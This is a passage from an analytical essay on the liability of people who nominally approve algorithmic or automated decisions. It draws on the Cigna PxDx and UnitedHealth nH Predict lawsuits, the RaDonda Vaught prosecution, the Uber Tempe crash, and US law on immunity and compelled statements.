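Three of the six plaintiffs lost their PxDx claims in the 2025 ruling, and a fourth, Abdulhussein Abbas, left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain, and only Dababneh still has the California claim. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and its witnesses are giving joint depositions for this case and *Snyder*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The parties asked to move the deadline for the plaintiffs'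 class certification brief to 29 October 2026, with the last reply due in March 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027.

Neither lawsuit names a reviewing doctor as a defendant. The California complaint lists fifty unnamed defendants ("Does") alongside the Cigna companies, but in May 2025 both sides said they did not expect to add anyone. It is unclear whether any reviewing doctor has testified or whether a licensing board has disciplined one.

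### Why the anonymous accounts were weak evidence

The reports were confidential rather than anonymous, because ProPublica's reporters knew who the doctors were. They had real effects, as a House committee opened an investigation into Cigna, according to HealthLeaders, and the patients based their complaint on the article. The article also helped Rentsch with the time limit for suing. Cigna had refused his insurance claim in 2018, but Drozd let his claim for breach of duty continue because Rentsch may not have actually known about PxDx until he read the article.

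An article can support a complaint, but it is much harder to use as proof. American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. The other side cannot question an unnamed doctor, and a reporter who has promised secrecy will normally refuse to identify one.

Cigna, by contrast, had a named witness: Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. She declared that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter to the patient, and that there were no such letters for three of the plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. Drozd accepted Kessel's account and ruled that those three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not sue over PxDx. A former reviewer's sworn statement might have contradicted Kessel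 or confirmed that Cigna always sent the letters.

Even a named reviewer could not have told the court much about an individual patient, because someone who signs 50 denials in ten seconds will not remember any of them. The reviewer could describe the routine, but the plaintiffs need records to show that their own claims were handled that way. The anonymous doctors were therefore most useful in telling outsiders which records to ask for.

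### What a named doctor would have risked

The two former doctors quoted on the system's unfairness said they stayed anonymous because they feared breaking their confidentiality agreements with Cigna. A doctor still working there could also have lost their job. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists.

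The doctor's licence was at risk too. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve an operation, because the refusal was a medical decision. A board that took the same view could treat a doctor's admission of signing thousands of denials without reading them as evidence of unprofessional conduct. The doctor could reply that the legal department had approved the system, but a board judges a doctor's conduct by professional standards, which an employer cannot waive.

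Lawsuits by patients were probably a smaller danger. Most PxDx claims involved a few hundred dollars, and Drozd's ruling confirmed that ERISA blocks state-law claims that seek lost benefits from an employee plan. The same rule would apply to a patient who sued the doctor for the price of a vitamin D test.

Staying silent did not fully protect the reviewers either. ProPublica published the names and totals of three medical directors from the scorecards, although none had responded to its reporters. The people who spoke under their own names were Muney and another former executive, Ron Howrigon. They had less to admit because they had managed the business rather than signed the denials.

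### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Staff at UnitedHealth appear to have faced more direct pressure to follow an algorithm. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs by comparing the patient with about six million others. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a fractured leg and ankle. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023.

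The health news site STAT reported that managers had told clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). Employees who missed the target risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), which draws on STAT's reporting. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive and a prominent critic of insurers. UnitedHealth says staff use the tool only as "a guide".

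One per cent of a projected 20-day stay is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm. If it applied to an average, they could give one patient an extra day only by taking a day from others. An employee could know a patient's condition well and still give what amounted to nominal approval, because the employer had removed their authority to depart from the estimate.

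The court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose much of what an insider might otherwise have had to reveal. On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted the plaintiffs all or part of six of the seven categories of documents they wanted, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that they can ask how the tool works, who designed it, and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' judgement. Those questions concern designers and managers more than the staff who applied the estimates. The order does not settle whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong. In September the plaintiffs were still preparing their expert evidence, which the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) made due on 14 October.

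### What California now requires of the reviewer

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, amended the same section of the Health and Safety Code that the Cigna patients rely on. It covers insurers that use an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity, so describing PxDx as only sorting software would not exempt it.

Under SB 1120, the tool may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional must make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. Someone who looks only at two codes and a coverage policy would struggle to meet this standard. But the law sets no minimum time per claim and no limit on how many claims a reviewer may decide.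 It also generally does not cover employers that fund their own health plans and hire an insurer only to run them, because ERISA shields those plans from state insurance law.

SB 1120 gives no immunity, confidentiality or protection from retaliation to a reviewer who reports having skipped the review. But California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report a suspected violation to a public agency or to a superior with authority over the matter, or who refuse to take part in a violation. A reviewer could refuse to sign a batch unread, or report the practice to the state regulator, and have a claim if the employer dismissed them for it. The section does not list journalists among the protected recipients, and it does not stop a medical board from acting on what the reviewer admits. SB 1120 makes that admission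 riskier because it lists what a reviewer must consider, and a board can compare the admission with that list.

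## The nurse RaDonda Vaught, convicted after reporting her own error

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, admitted her error under her own name, unlike the former Cigna doctors who described their work to reporters anonymously. In December 2017 she gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and she told the patient's doctors the same day. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, the state nursing board revoked her licence, and in March 2022 a jury convicted her of two felonies.

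Vaught confused two drugs by accident, and error-reporting schemes exist for accidents. But she got the wrong drug after deliberately overriding a safeguard, which, by her account, nurses at the hospital did every day. Her case did not involve nominal approval, but the override is the part of her conduct that resembles approving something unread, and prosecutors made it central to their argument.

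### From the order to the injection

Charlene Murphey, 75, had come to the hospital with a brain bleed. She was improving, and staff were preparing to discharge her, according to KFF Health News. On 26 December her doctors sent her for a PET scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. Murphey's nurse asked Vaught to take it to radiology. Vaught was the "help-all" nurse that day, assisting wherever the ward needed her, and she had a trainee with her.

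A computerised cabinet dispensed the ward's drugs. Normally a pharmacist reviews an order before a nurse takes the drug out, but an override function lets nurses skip the review in urgent cases. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, later inspected the hospital. CMS's *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) gives these times, mostly from the cabinet's log:

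- 2:47 pm: the order for Versed enters the system.
- 2:49 pm: a pharmacist verifies it.
- 2:59 pm: Vaught uses the override and takes out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.
- 3:29 pm: staff call an emergency team to the scanning area.

Vaught described the ten minutes before the override to inspectors in a telephone interview. ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203*, a doctor's video blog, reproduces her account from the CMS report. She looked for Versed under Murphey's profile and could not find it, because the cabinet listed it by its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list while talking to the trainee. The pharmacist had already cleared the right drug, so she did not need the override to get it, and using the override gave her access to the wrong one.

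Vaught passed several warnings. A red box on the override screen restricted overrides to urgent orders. The head of the hospital's medication safety programme testified that the cabinet also had a pop-up message and a label on the drawer pocket for paralysing drugs, according to NewsChannel 5's *Trial of RaDonda Vaught* (2022). The vial had a red top with the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is also a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. Vaught looked at the back of the vial for mixing directions but did not check the name. Court documents cited by WAER (2022) mention at least five warnings or pop-ups, while WBIR reports that prosecutors counted at least ten "warnings and red flags".

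Vaught injected the drug and left. Murphey lay in a side room for perhaps half an hour before a porter noticed she was unresponsive. She was within view of a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. Staff restarted her heart, but she had probably suffered severe brain damage, and she died early the next morning.

### What the hospital contributed

Vaught told the nursing board in 2021 that a recent upgrade to the hospital's records system had caused long delays at the cabinets, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them. She said even a bag of fluids required an override, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied this, but a former colleague called as a witness by the prosecution testified that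 all the nurses faced delays and could use overrides to avoid them. According to Becker’s Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*, Vaught also said that Murphey's care had required at least 20 overrides in three days, which is about one every three or four hours.

Radiology had no barcode scanner, which nurses use to match a drug to the patient's order before giving it. In November 2018, almost a year after the death, the inspectors heard that the installation was still pending.

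Staff failed to monitor Murphey after the injection partly because of poor communication. A radiology technician told the inspectors that radiology's own nurses had declined to give the Versed because the patient would need monitoring. The technician then asked Murphey's ward nurse whether Murphey would need monitoring, and the ward nurse said no. The hospital's policies did not specify how to monitor patients after such drugs, and its list of high-risk drugs for adults left out Versed. The hospital also had no job description for a help-all nurse.

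CMS records that the hospital removed vecuronium from the override list in March 2018, before the federal inspection. It renamed the drugs in the cabinet only after the inspection, so that a nurse has to type "PARA" to find any paralysing agent. Leanna Craft, a nurse educator and the only defence witness, therefore overstated the delay when she testified that the hospital changed nothing until the inspection.

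The delays explain why an override seemed normal to Vaught, and a scanner would probably have caught the mistake. But none of this explains why she did not read the label on the vial, which she held for the whole walk to radiology.

### Her report and the hospital's silence

Murphey's nurse noticed the error first, after looking at the leftover vial, and told Vaught that it was not Versed. Vaught then went into Murphey's room, where the doctors were discussing what could have happened, and told them that she had given vecuronium and that it was her mistake. She could hardly have hidden the error from the ward by then, but she could have left someone else to tell the doctors.

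The hospital was less open with outsiders. A doctor phoned the county medical examiner about the death, but the inspectors found no record that the doctor mentioned the drug. KFF Health News reports that the hospital described the death as natural. The hospital also settled with Murphey's family on terms that barred them from discussing it publicly. CMS found that the hospital had not reported the incident to the state health department, which Tennessee law requires in cases of neglect. In its correction plan, the hospital said that the plan was not an admission and that it was asking the state which events it had to report.

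Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. CMS warned that it would end the hospital's Medicare agreement on 9 December 2018 unless the hospital fixed the deficiencies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. CMS accepted the hospital's correction plan ten days before that deadline, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018). Meanwhile, the health department alerted the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI), the state's detective agency.

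The TBI investigated only Vaught. Its agent, Ramona Smith, testified that the health department believed the hospital "carried a heavy burden of responsibility" but had not disciplined it because the law required gross negligence. A tip about an error that the hospital had kept quiet led to the prosecution of the nurse who had admitted it. Anonymity protected the tipster but not Vaught, whose name was already in the cabinet's log.

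### Which of her statements prosecutors used

Vaught gave her account at least five times:

1. To the doctors and nurses, on the day.
2. To the hospital's risk managers, by telephone, in the days that followed. Hospital policy required every employee to report such events. (Whether a duty of that kind makes a statement "compelled" comes up with the Uber test driver.)
3. To the federal inspectors, on 5 November 2018.
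4. To the TBI, in a recorded interview.
5. To the nursing board, in July 2021, while she was awaiting trial.

The TBI interview hurt Vaught's defense the most. The jury heard the recording, and the Associated Press reported that prosecutor Brittani Flatt quoted Vaught's admissions from it in her closing argument, including "I shouldn't have overridden, because it wasn't an emergency". Vaught's lawyer, Peter Strianse, quoted what Smith told her at the end of the interview: "Error is error. We're all human." When Strianse told the state's nursing expert that Vaught had fully disclosed her error, the expert disagreed, then listed everything Vaught had admitted.

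The federal interview probably helped prosecutors too. Becker's Hospital Review's *Safeguards 'overridden' in Vanderbilt nurse's medication error that led to patient's death* infers from remarks by the district attorney's spokesperson that prosecutors built their case on the CMS findings, which include Vaught's account. It is unclear whether they used her testimony to the board or anything she told the risk managers. She chose not to testify at trial.

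Prosecutors could have proved most of what she did without her statements. They had the log, the vial and the bag on which she had written "Versed". Her statements helped them prove what she had been thinking, because she admitted that she had noticed the powder, had not read the name and knew there was no emergency. Use immunity would have kept those admissions out of evidence but still allowed prosecutors to use the log. The privilege in the federal Patient Safety Act, discussed later, would not have applied to an interview with detectives.

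The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, wrote that Vaught had not thought to protect herself until the state charged her. ISMP called her "the poster child for event reporting" in *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022).

### The verdict, the sentence and the licence

In early 2019 a grand jury indicted Vaught for reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The defence argued, among other things, that the state could not prove that the injection killed Murphey. The original death certificate attributed the death to the brain bleed and cardiac arrest. A year later, without an autopsy, the medical examiner issued a second certificate naming vecuronium. Witnesses also disagreed about how much of the drug Vaught had injected.

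On 25 March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge than reckless homicide, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. She faced up to eight years in prison. On 13 May Judge Jennifer Smith gave her three years' probation with judicial diversion, which erases the conviction if the offender completes probation. The judge cited her remorse, her clean record and the fact that she would never nurse again, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. Court TV reported in *Ex-nurse sentenced to probation in patient medication death* (2022) that prosecutors opposed diversion but not probation. Vaught completed her probation in May 2025, according to EBSCO.

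Vaught has not regained her nursing licence. In 2018 the health department told her in a letter that her case "did not merit further action" (Farmer, *Former TN nurse sentenced for fatal dosing error seeks license return* (2023)), but it later reopened the case on the same facts, according to Midpage's *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing* (2025). The board voted unanimously to revoke her licence and fined her $3,000 (NewsChannel 5, *That is the unsafest practice there is* (2021)). The Tennessee Court of Appeals rejected her challenge in March 2025. A regulator's decision to close a file is therefore much weaker protection than a penalty waiver, which commits the regulator in advance.

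### Was a routine override reckless?

To convict Vaught of reckless homicide, the state had to show that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death. Prosecutors argued that the warnings and her training made the risk obvious, and that going on was like driving with her eyes closed. Flatt told the jury that Vaught knew what the job required and "just didn't do it". The state's expert said that a nurse without a scanner should not give the drug or, if the patient cannot wait, should ask a colleague to check it. The district attorney's office said the case was about one careless nurse and not about nursing.

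ISMP replied that the prosecutors had shown that Vaught disregarded rules, but not that she saw a serious risk and accepted it. Under a just culture, as ISMP describes it, managers console someone who makes an error, coach someone who takes a risk without seeing it or because they believe it is justified, and punish only someone who sees a serious risk and takes it anyway. Nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day without harm, so Vaught had little reason to see danger in it. ISMP adds that it had published advice in 2016 on storing these drugs safely, and that nurses at other hospitals had also typed "VE" for Versed and received vecuronium.

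The jury seems to have accepted part of that argument. It rejected recklessness and found negligence, which requires only that a person should have seen the risk. ISMP calls the whole verdict a travesty and does not credit the jurors for making this distinction.

A nominal approver would find ISMP's argument harder to use. The claims reviewer in the invented example knows that some of the unread recommendations are wrong, so approving them is closer to consciously taking a risk. The reviewer can still say that the employer had accepted the risk and that refusing would have changed nothing, but those points concern who should be blamed and don't show that the reviewer failed to see the danger. ISMP concedes that admitting a broken rule is much harder than admitting a mistake, and that there is too often "no middle ground" between the two.

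### Did nurses stop reporting?

Nursing and safety organisations predicted that the conviction would discourage staff from reporting errors. ISMP's reasoning is most persuasive for harmless errors, because colleagues are likely to find out anyway when a patient dies. If a nurse takes the wrong drug through an override and notices in time, nobody else need know, and the conviction gives the nurse a reason to keep quiet. Hospitals learn a great deal from such cases.

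The most direct evidence comes from Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*. A nurse on the research team interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital, recruited between May and July 2022 through posters and word of mouth. All eight agreed that publicity about errors like Vaught's might affect prompt reporting. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had not reported them.

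Eight volunteers cannot show how common the fear is, and people who agree to discuss a notorious prosecution may be more worried than most. Recruitment also began two days after the sentencing, when feelings were strongest. More importantly, the nurses were describing what they and others might do, and the study did not count actual error reports.

Fear of blame was widespread before the verdict. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, cites a federal survey of 191,977 staff at 320 hospitals, published in 2021. More than 45 per cent thought that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59 per cent worried that mistakes went into their personnel file. The figures had improved slightly over the previous decade. They provide a baseline, but a later survey would have to show a break in that trend to suggest that Vaught's conviction had an effect, and the pandemic would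 make even a break hard to interpret.

The Washington State Nurses Association surveyed nurses after the 2011 suicide of Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse who had made a fatal dosing error. Close to a third said they hesitated to report errors because of punitive reactions from management, according to Dekeseredy and colleagues. This is suggestive, but without a figure from before the case, the survey does not measure the case's effect either.

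None of this establishes whether nurses reported fewer errors after March 2022. Comparing the number of reports before and after the verdict would help, though a fall could mean that nurses made fewer errors rather than that they reported a smaller share of them. There is some evidence that the case made nurses more cautious about overrides. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override for anything beyond basic saline, even if it delayed care, and one of the eight interviewees also said that she would be more cautious. Prosecutors might call this successful deterrence, but it works only if somebody also repairs the cabinets, because otherwise patients wait longer for their drugs.

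### Kentucky's law

The nurses who organised the protest outside Vaught's sentencing wanted legislation "in every state" against the prosecution of medical errors. Kentucky was the first state to pass such a law, according to Dekeseredy and colleagues. House Bill 159, of March 2024, gives healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for harm caused by an act or omission in their health work. The exceptions include wilful, malicious or intentional conduct.

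Where the immunity applies, it has the effect of transactional immunity. It covers the act whether or not the nurse reports it, so it removes a reason to stay silent but adds no incentive to report. The employer and the licensing board can still act. In Vaught's case, their penalties came first and have lasted longer than her criminal sentence, since she has finished her probation but still has no licence.

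Whether such a law would cover a nominal approval depends on what "intentional" refers to. A doctor who signs an AI recommendation unread intends to skip the review but not to cause harm. The doctor is immune if the exception requires intended harm, but not if an intended breach of duty is enough. Immunity laws often exclude gross negligence as well, and a law with that exclusion might not have protected Vaught, whom the jury convicted of gross neglect. For an insurer's claims reviewer, it is also unclear whether approving a denial counts as health work.

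### Logs, warnings and AI oversight

Software for reviewing AI outputs can produce the same kind of evidence as the medication cabinet, which was not AI. The cabinet recorded the override to the minute, and prosecutors could count the warnings Vaught had passed. No log recorded the missing scanner or the decision to let nurses search for drugs by two letters, so inspectors had to interview staff and read policies to find the hospital's failings. ISMP complains that the jury heard too little about those failings.

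Adding warnings to a review screen can therefore shift blame onto the reviewer as well as prevent errors. If a vendor puts a "check before approving" message on every case, a reviewer with 400 cases a day will dismiss it 400 times, and a prosecutor can present each click as a conscious choice. A nurse in the interview study said there are so many alerts that they stop meaning anything.

Vaught's override was visible in the log as an exception to normal procedure, but an unread approval may trigger no warning because approving is the normal step. The incriminating entry would be the time spent on the review, such as the 1.2 seconds at Cigna.

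The same log can also help the operator if it records their colleagues' actions. ISMP notes that various nurses had used overrides to give Murphey almost two dozen drugs in the days before she died, which is the best available evidence that Vaught's override was ordinary practice. To make the same argument, an AI reviewer would need their colleagues' approval times, which the employer holds. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Logs kept only that long could be gone before an investigation begins, since federal inspectors arrived at Vanderbilt ten months after Murphey's death and the indictment came after that.

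## The Uber test driver in Tempe and the law on compelled statements

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and the automated system, and to take over if the system failed. Unlike RaDonda Vaught, who had admitted her error at once, Vasquez told investigators she had been doing her job, and electronic records contradicted her.

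The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents to prevent future ones, interviewed Vasquez while the police were building a criminal case. When an investigator or an employer requires an operator to explain what happened, whether a prosecutor in the United States can use the answer depends mostly on who required it.

### What the NTSB found

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) explains that it classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and that nearly every change made it restart its prediction of her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration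 for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

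That left Vasquez, and video from a camera facing her shows that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Her personal phone was streaming a television talent show, *The Voice*, for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on her company phone.

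The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her personal phone. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. In 39 minutes on public roads that night, the car had signaled her to take over once, for a few seconds.

The report is at least as critical of Uber. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. Uber then gave both tasks to a single driver, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Wired reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving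 truck division emailed executives and lawyers to ask for a second person in every car.

### How close this is to nominal approval

Vasquez did not approve anything, but her presence in the seat signaled to Uber and the public that somebody was watching the road. In that sense, she resembles a reviewer who certifies a review that did not happen.

The argument that the employer expected the conduct is weaker for her than for the claims reviewer in the invented example. The reviewer could not have opened 400 files a day, but nothing about the driver's job required her to look at a phone. Uber banned phones, and a poster in its garage reminded drivers of the ban. Uber could still have expected that some drivers, alone for hours in a car that mostly drove itself, would stop paying attention. It had already caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, of whom it retrained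 nine and dismissed nine.

Uber encouraged drivers to report their own violations as well as their colleagues'. Adam Caplinger, a test driver in Pittsburgh, reported having taken a photo at a red light on the first day alone in the car. Managers then showed Caplinger video that also showed typing on the phone, which Caplinger had not remembered. They said they had to set an example and dismissed Caplinger. The policy did not waive penalties for drivers who reported themselves, so a driver who had heard about Caplinger would have had good reason not to use it.

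### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The letter gives no reasons. It predates the NTSB's final report by eight months, so Polk did not have the agency's conclusions about Uber's safety culture. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County and advised getting an expert analysis of what a driver could have seen.

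An Uber insider, a technical program manager, had meanwhile called the lead detective. In the recorded 48-minute call, the manager said that Vasquez might take too much of the blame and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to put cars on the road. The call seems to have had little effect.

Maricopa prosecutors took their evidence to a grand jury in August 2020. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, dates the charge of negligent homicide against Vasquez to 15 September. She faced four to eight years in prison. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour if the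 offender completes probation. It is unclear whether a court has done so.

The driver fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone quite well, except that she had more control over her own attention than the operators at Three Mile Island had over their instruments.

### Two investigations of one crash

The safety inquiry and the criminal investigation shared people, places and evidence from the start:

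- **19 March 2018, after midnight:** A police officer reads Vasquez her Miranda rights, the warning that she may stay silent and that prosecutors can use what she says. She asks whether she needs a lawyer. The officer replies that the case could "go criminal" but that he does not expect it to. She keeps talking.
- **20 March:** Police collect her phones. She tells them that her lawyer does not want her to answer questions.
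- **21 March:** Uber's managers meet the Tempe police and federal investigators, including the NTSB, and say that avoiding Herzberg was Vasquez's job.
- **22 March:** Police test how far away a driver could see a pedestrian, with NTSB investigators present.
- **Mid-April:** Vasquez answers the NTSB's questions for three hours, accompanied by a lawyer whom Uber is paying for and by Uber's own lawyer.
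- **Late May:** Hulu, the streaming service, answers a police search warrant.

The driver had told the police that both phones were in the car but that she had not been using them, according to Phoenix New Times. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no alerts or entries at that time. Hulu's records showed that her account was streaming from 9:16 to 9:59 pm, and the crash happened at 9:58. The police put all this in a 318-page report, in which they called the crash "entirely avoidable". Claims Journal (2018) noted that the report refuted what she had told the NTSB.

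On her lawyer's advice, she stopped answering the police, but a month later she gave the NTSB a full interview. The NTSB was already working with the police and used the phone records they had obtained, though someone in her position might easily have thought its interview was safer because the agency does not prosecute anyone. Its public report printed her answers next to the records that contradicted them. If she had instead admitted to the NTSB that she was looking at a phone, that admission would have been just as public, and prosecutors could have read it nine months before they went to the grand jury.

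### What the accident-report law keeps out of court

Under 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), neither side in a lawsuit for damages over an accident can use any part of the NTSB's report on that accident.

The section covers the agency's own report, including its finding of probable cause, even when a party wants the report only for its facts. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* reports that in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, a federal court in Washington State struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that factual information is admissible.

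But the NTSB's investigators also write separate factual reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for NTSB testimony states that there is "no statutory bar" to admitting these reports in litigation, and that the NTSB does not object. In a major investigation, they include the reports of the specialists who each lead a group of investigators. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe car is probably one of these. A plaintiff can therefore show a jury much of the evidence behind the NTSB's conclusions, though not the conclusions themselves.

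Section 1154(b) also does not mention criminal trials, so it would not stop prosecutors from using the report, though they would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules of evidence, including the rule against hearsay. The section protects people and companies who may have to pay damages, whereas Vasquez needed protection from prison. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. Vasquez might even have wanted a jury to read the report, because so much of it concerns Uber's failings.

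### The privilege against self-incrimination and what can replace it

The accident statute does not protect operators, so they have to rely on the Constitution. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that people can claim this privilege in any proceeding, civil or criminal, and that it covers any answer that a witness reasonably believes could be used in a prosecution or could lead to other evidence. Vasquez could have claimed it in the NTSB interview, but she answered the questions, and the privilege does not protect answers that a person gives freely.

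The government can override the privilege by giving the witness immunity. In *Kastigar*, grand jury witnesses in California refused to testify even after a court order gave them immunity under a 1970 federal law, and a judge jailed them for contempt. They argued that the government had to offer transactional immunity, which would bar any prosecution over the matters they described. Federal law had generally offered that since 1893, after the Supreme Court struck down a narrower immunity that stopped prosecutors from quoting a witness's testimony but let them use it to find other evidence.

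The 1970 law bars the use of the testimony and of anything "directly or indirectly derived" from it, except in prosecutions for perjury or false statements. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was enough, because it leaves witnesses in roughly the same position as if they had stayed silent. Prosecutors can still charge the witness, but they have to prove that all their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that only the government would know where its evidence had come from.

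Prosecutors sometimes fail this test. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under a grant of immunity. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because trial witnesses might have drawn on that testimony. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Suppose a prosecutor gives the claims reviewer this kind of immunity and asks about the 380 unread files. If investigators learn from the answers that the insurer logs which files each reviewer opened, and only then ask for the log, they will struggle to use it against the reviewer. They can use it if they had copied it a week earlier. *Derivative Use Immunity*, in an archived Department of Justice manual, says the government may still prosecute a witness with evidence it obtained independently. The reviewer usually doesn't know what evidence investigators already have.

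The *Kastigar* opinion also explains that immunity laws exist because, for many offences, the only people who can give useful evidence are "those implicated in the crime". A nominal approver fits this description well. But formal immunity comes with a court order to testify, and an operator who goes to a regulator unprompted has no such order.

### Answer or lose your job

Employers can pressure a witness without a court order. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state investigators questioned police officers about fixing traffic tickets. They warned each officer that prosecutors might use the answers, that the officer could refuse to incriminate himself, and that refusing would cost him his job. The officers answered, and prosecutors used some of the answers to convict them.

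The Court reversed the convictions by five votes to four. Justice William Douglas wrote that a choice between losing one's livelihood and incriminating oneself is "the antithesis of free choice". Prosecutors therefore may not use statements that the state obtains by threatening to remove someone from public office. Justice John Harlan argued in dissent that the interviews had been courteous, and that the police chief, Edward Garrity, had personally arranged the room for some of them. But the majority objected to the threat itself, regardless of how politely anyone made it.

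Douglas distinguished these officers from someone who is "anxious to make a clean breast of the whole affair" and volunteers the information. The distinction is awkward for anyone who wants operators to come forward, because it lets officers keep statements made under threat out of a criminal trial, but not voluntary confessions.

A private employee doesn't have the officers' protection either. The Fifth Amendment restrains the government, not a private company that tells an employee to answer or be dismissed. In most American states the company may lawfully make that threat, because it can dismiss staff for almost any reason. It can then give its notes of the interview to prosecutors. Its lawyers normally begin such an interview by explaining that they represent the company, and that only the company decides whether to keep the conversation confidential. GMAC likewise controlled the privilege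 that its lawyers invoked during Jeffrey Stephan's deposition.

Two people who approve AI recommendations in the same way can therefore have different rights. If a state benefits agency threatens to dismiss a caseworker for refusing to explain their approvals, *Garrity* bars prosecutors from using the answers in a criminal trial. If an insurer makes the same threat to a claims reviewer, prosecutors can probably use the answers.

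### When prosecutors stand behind the employer

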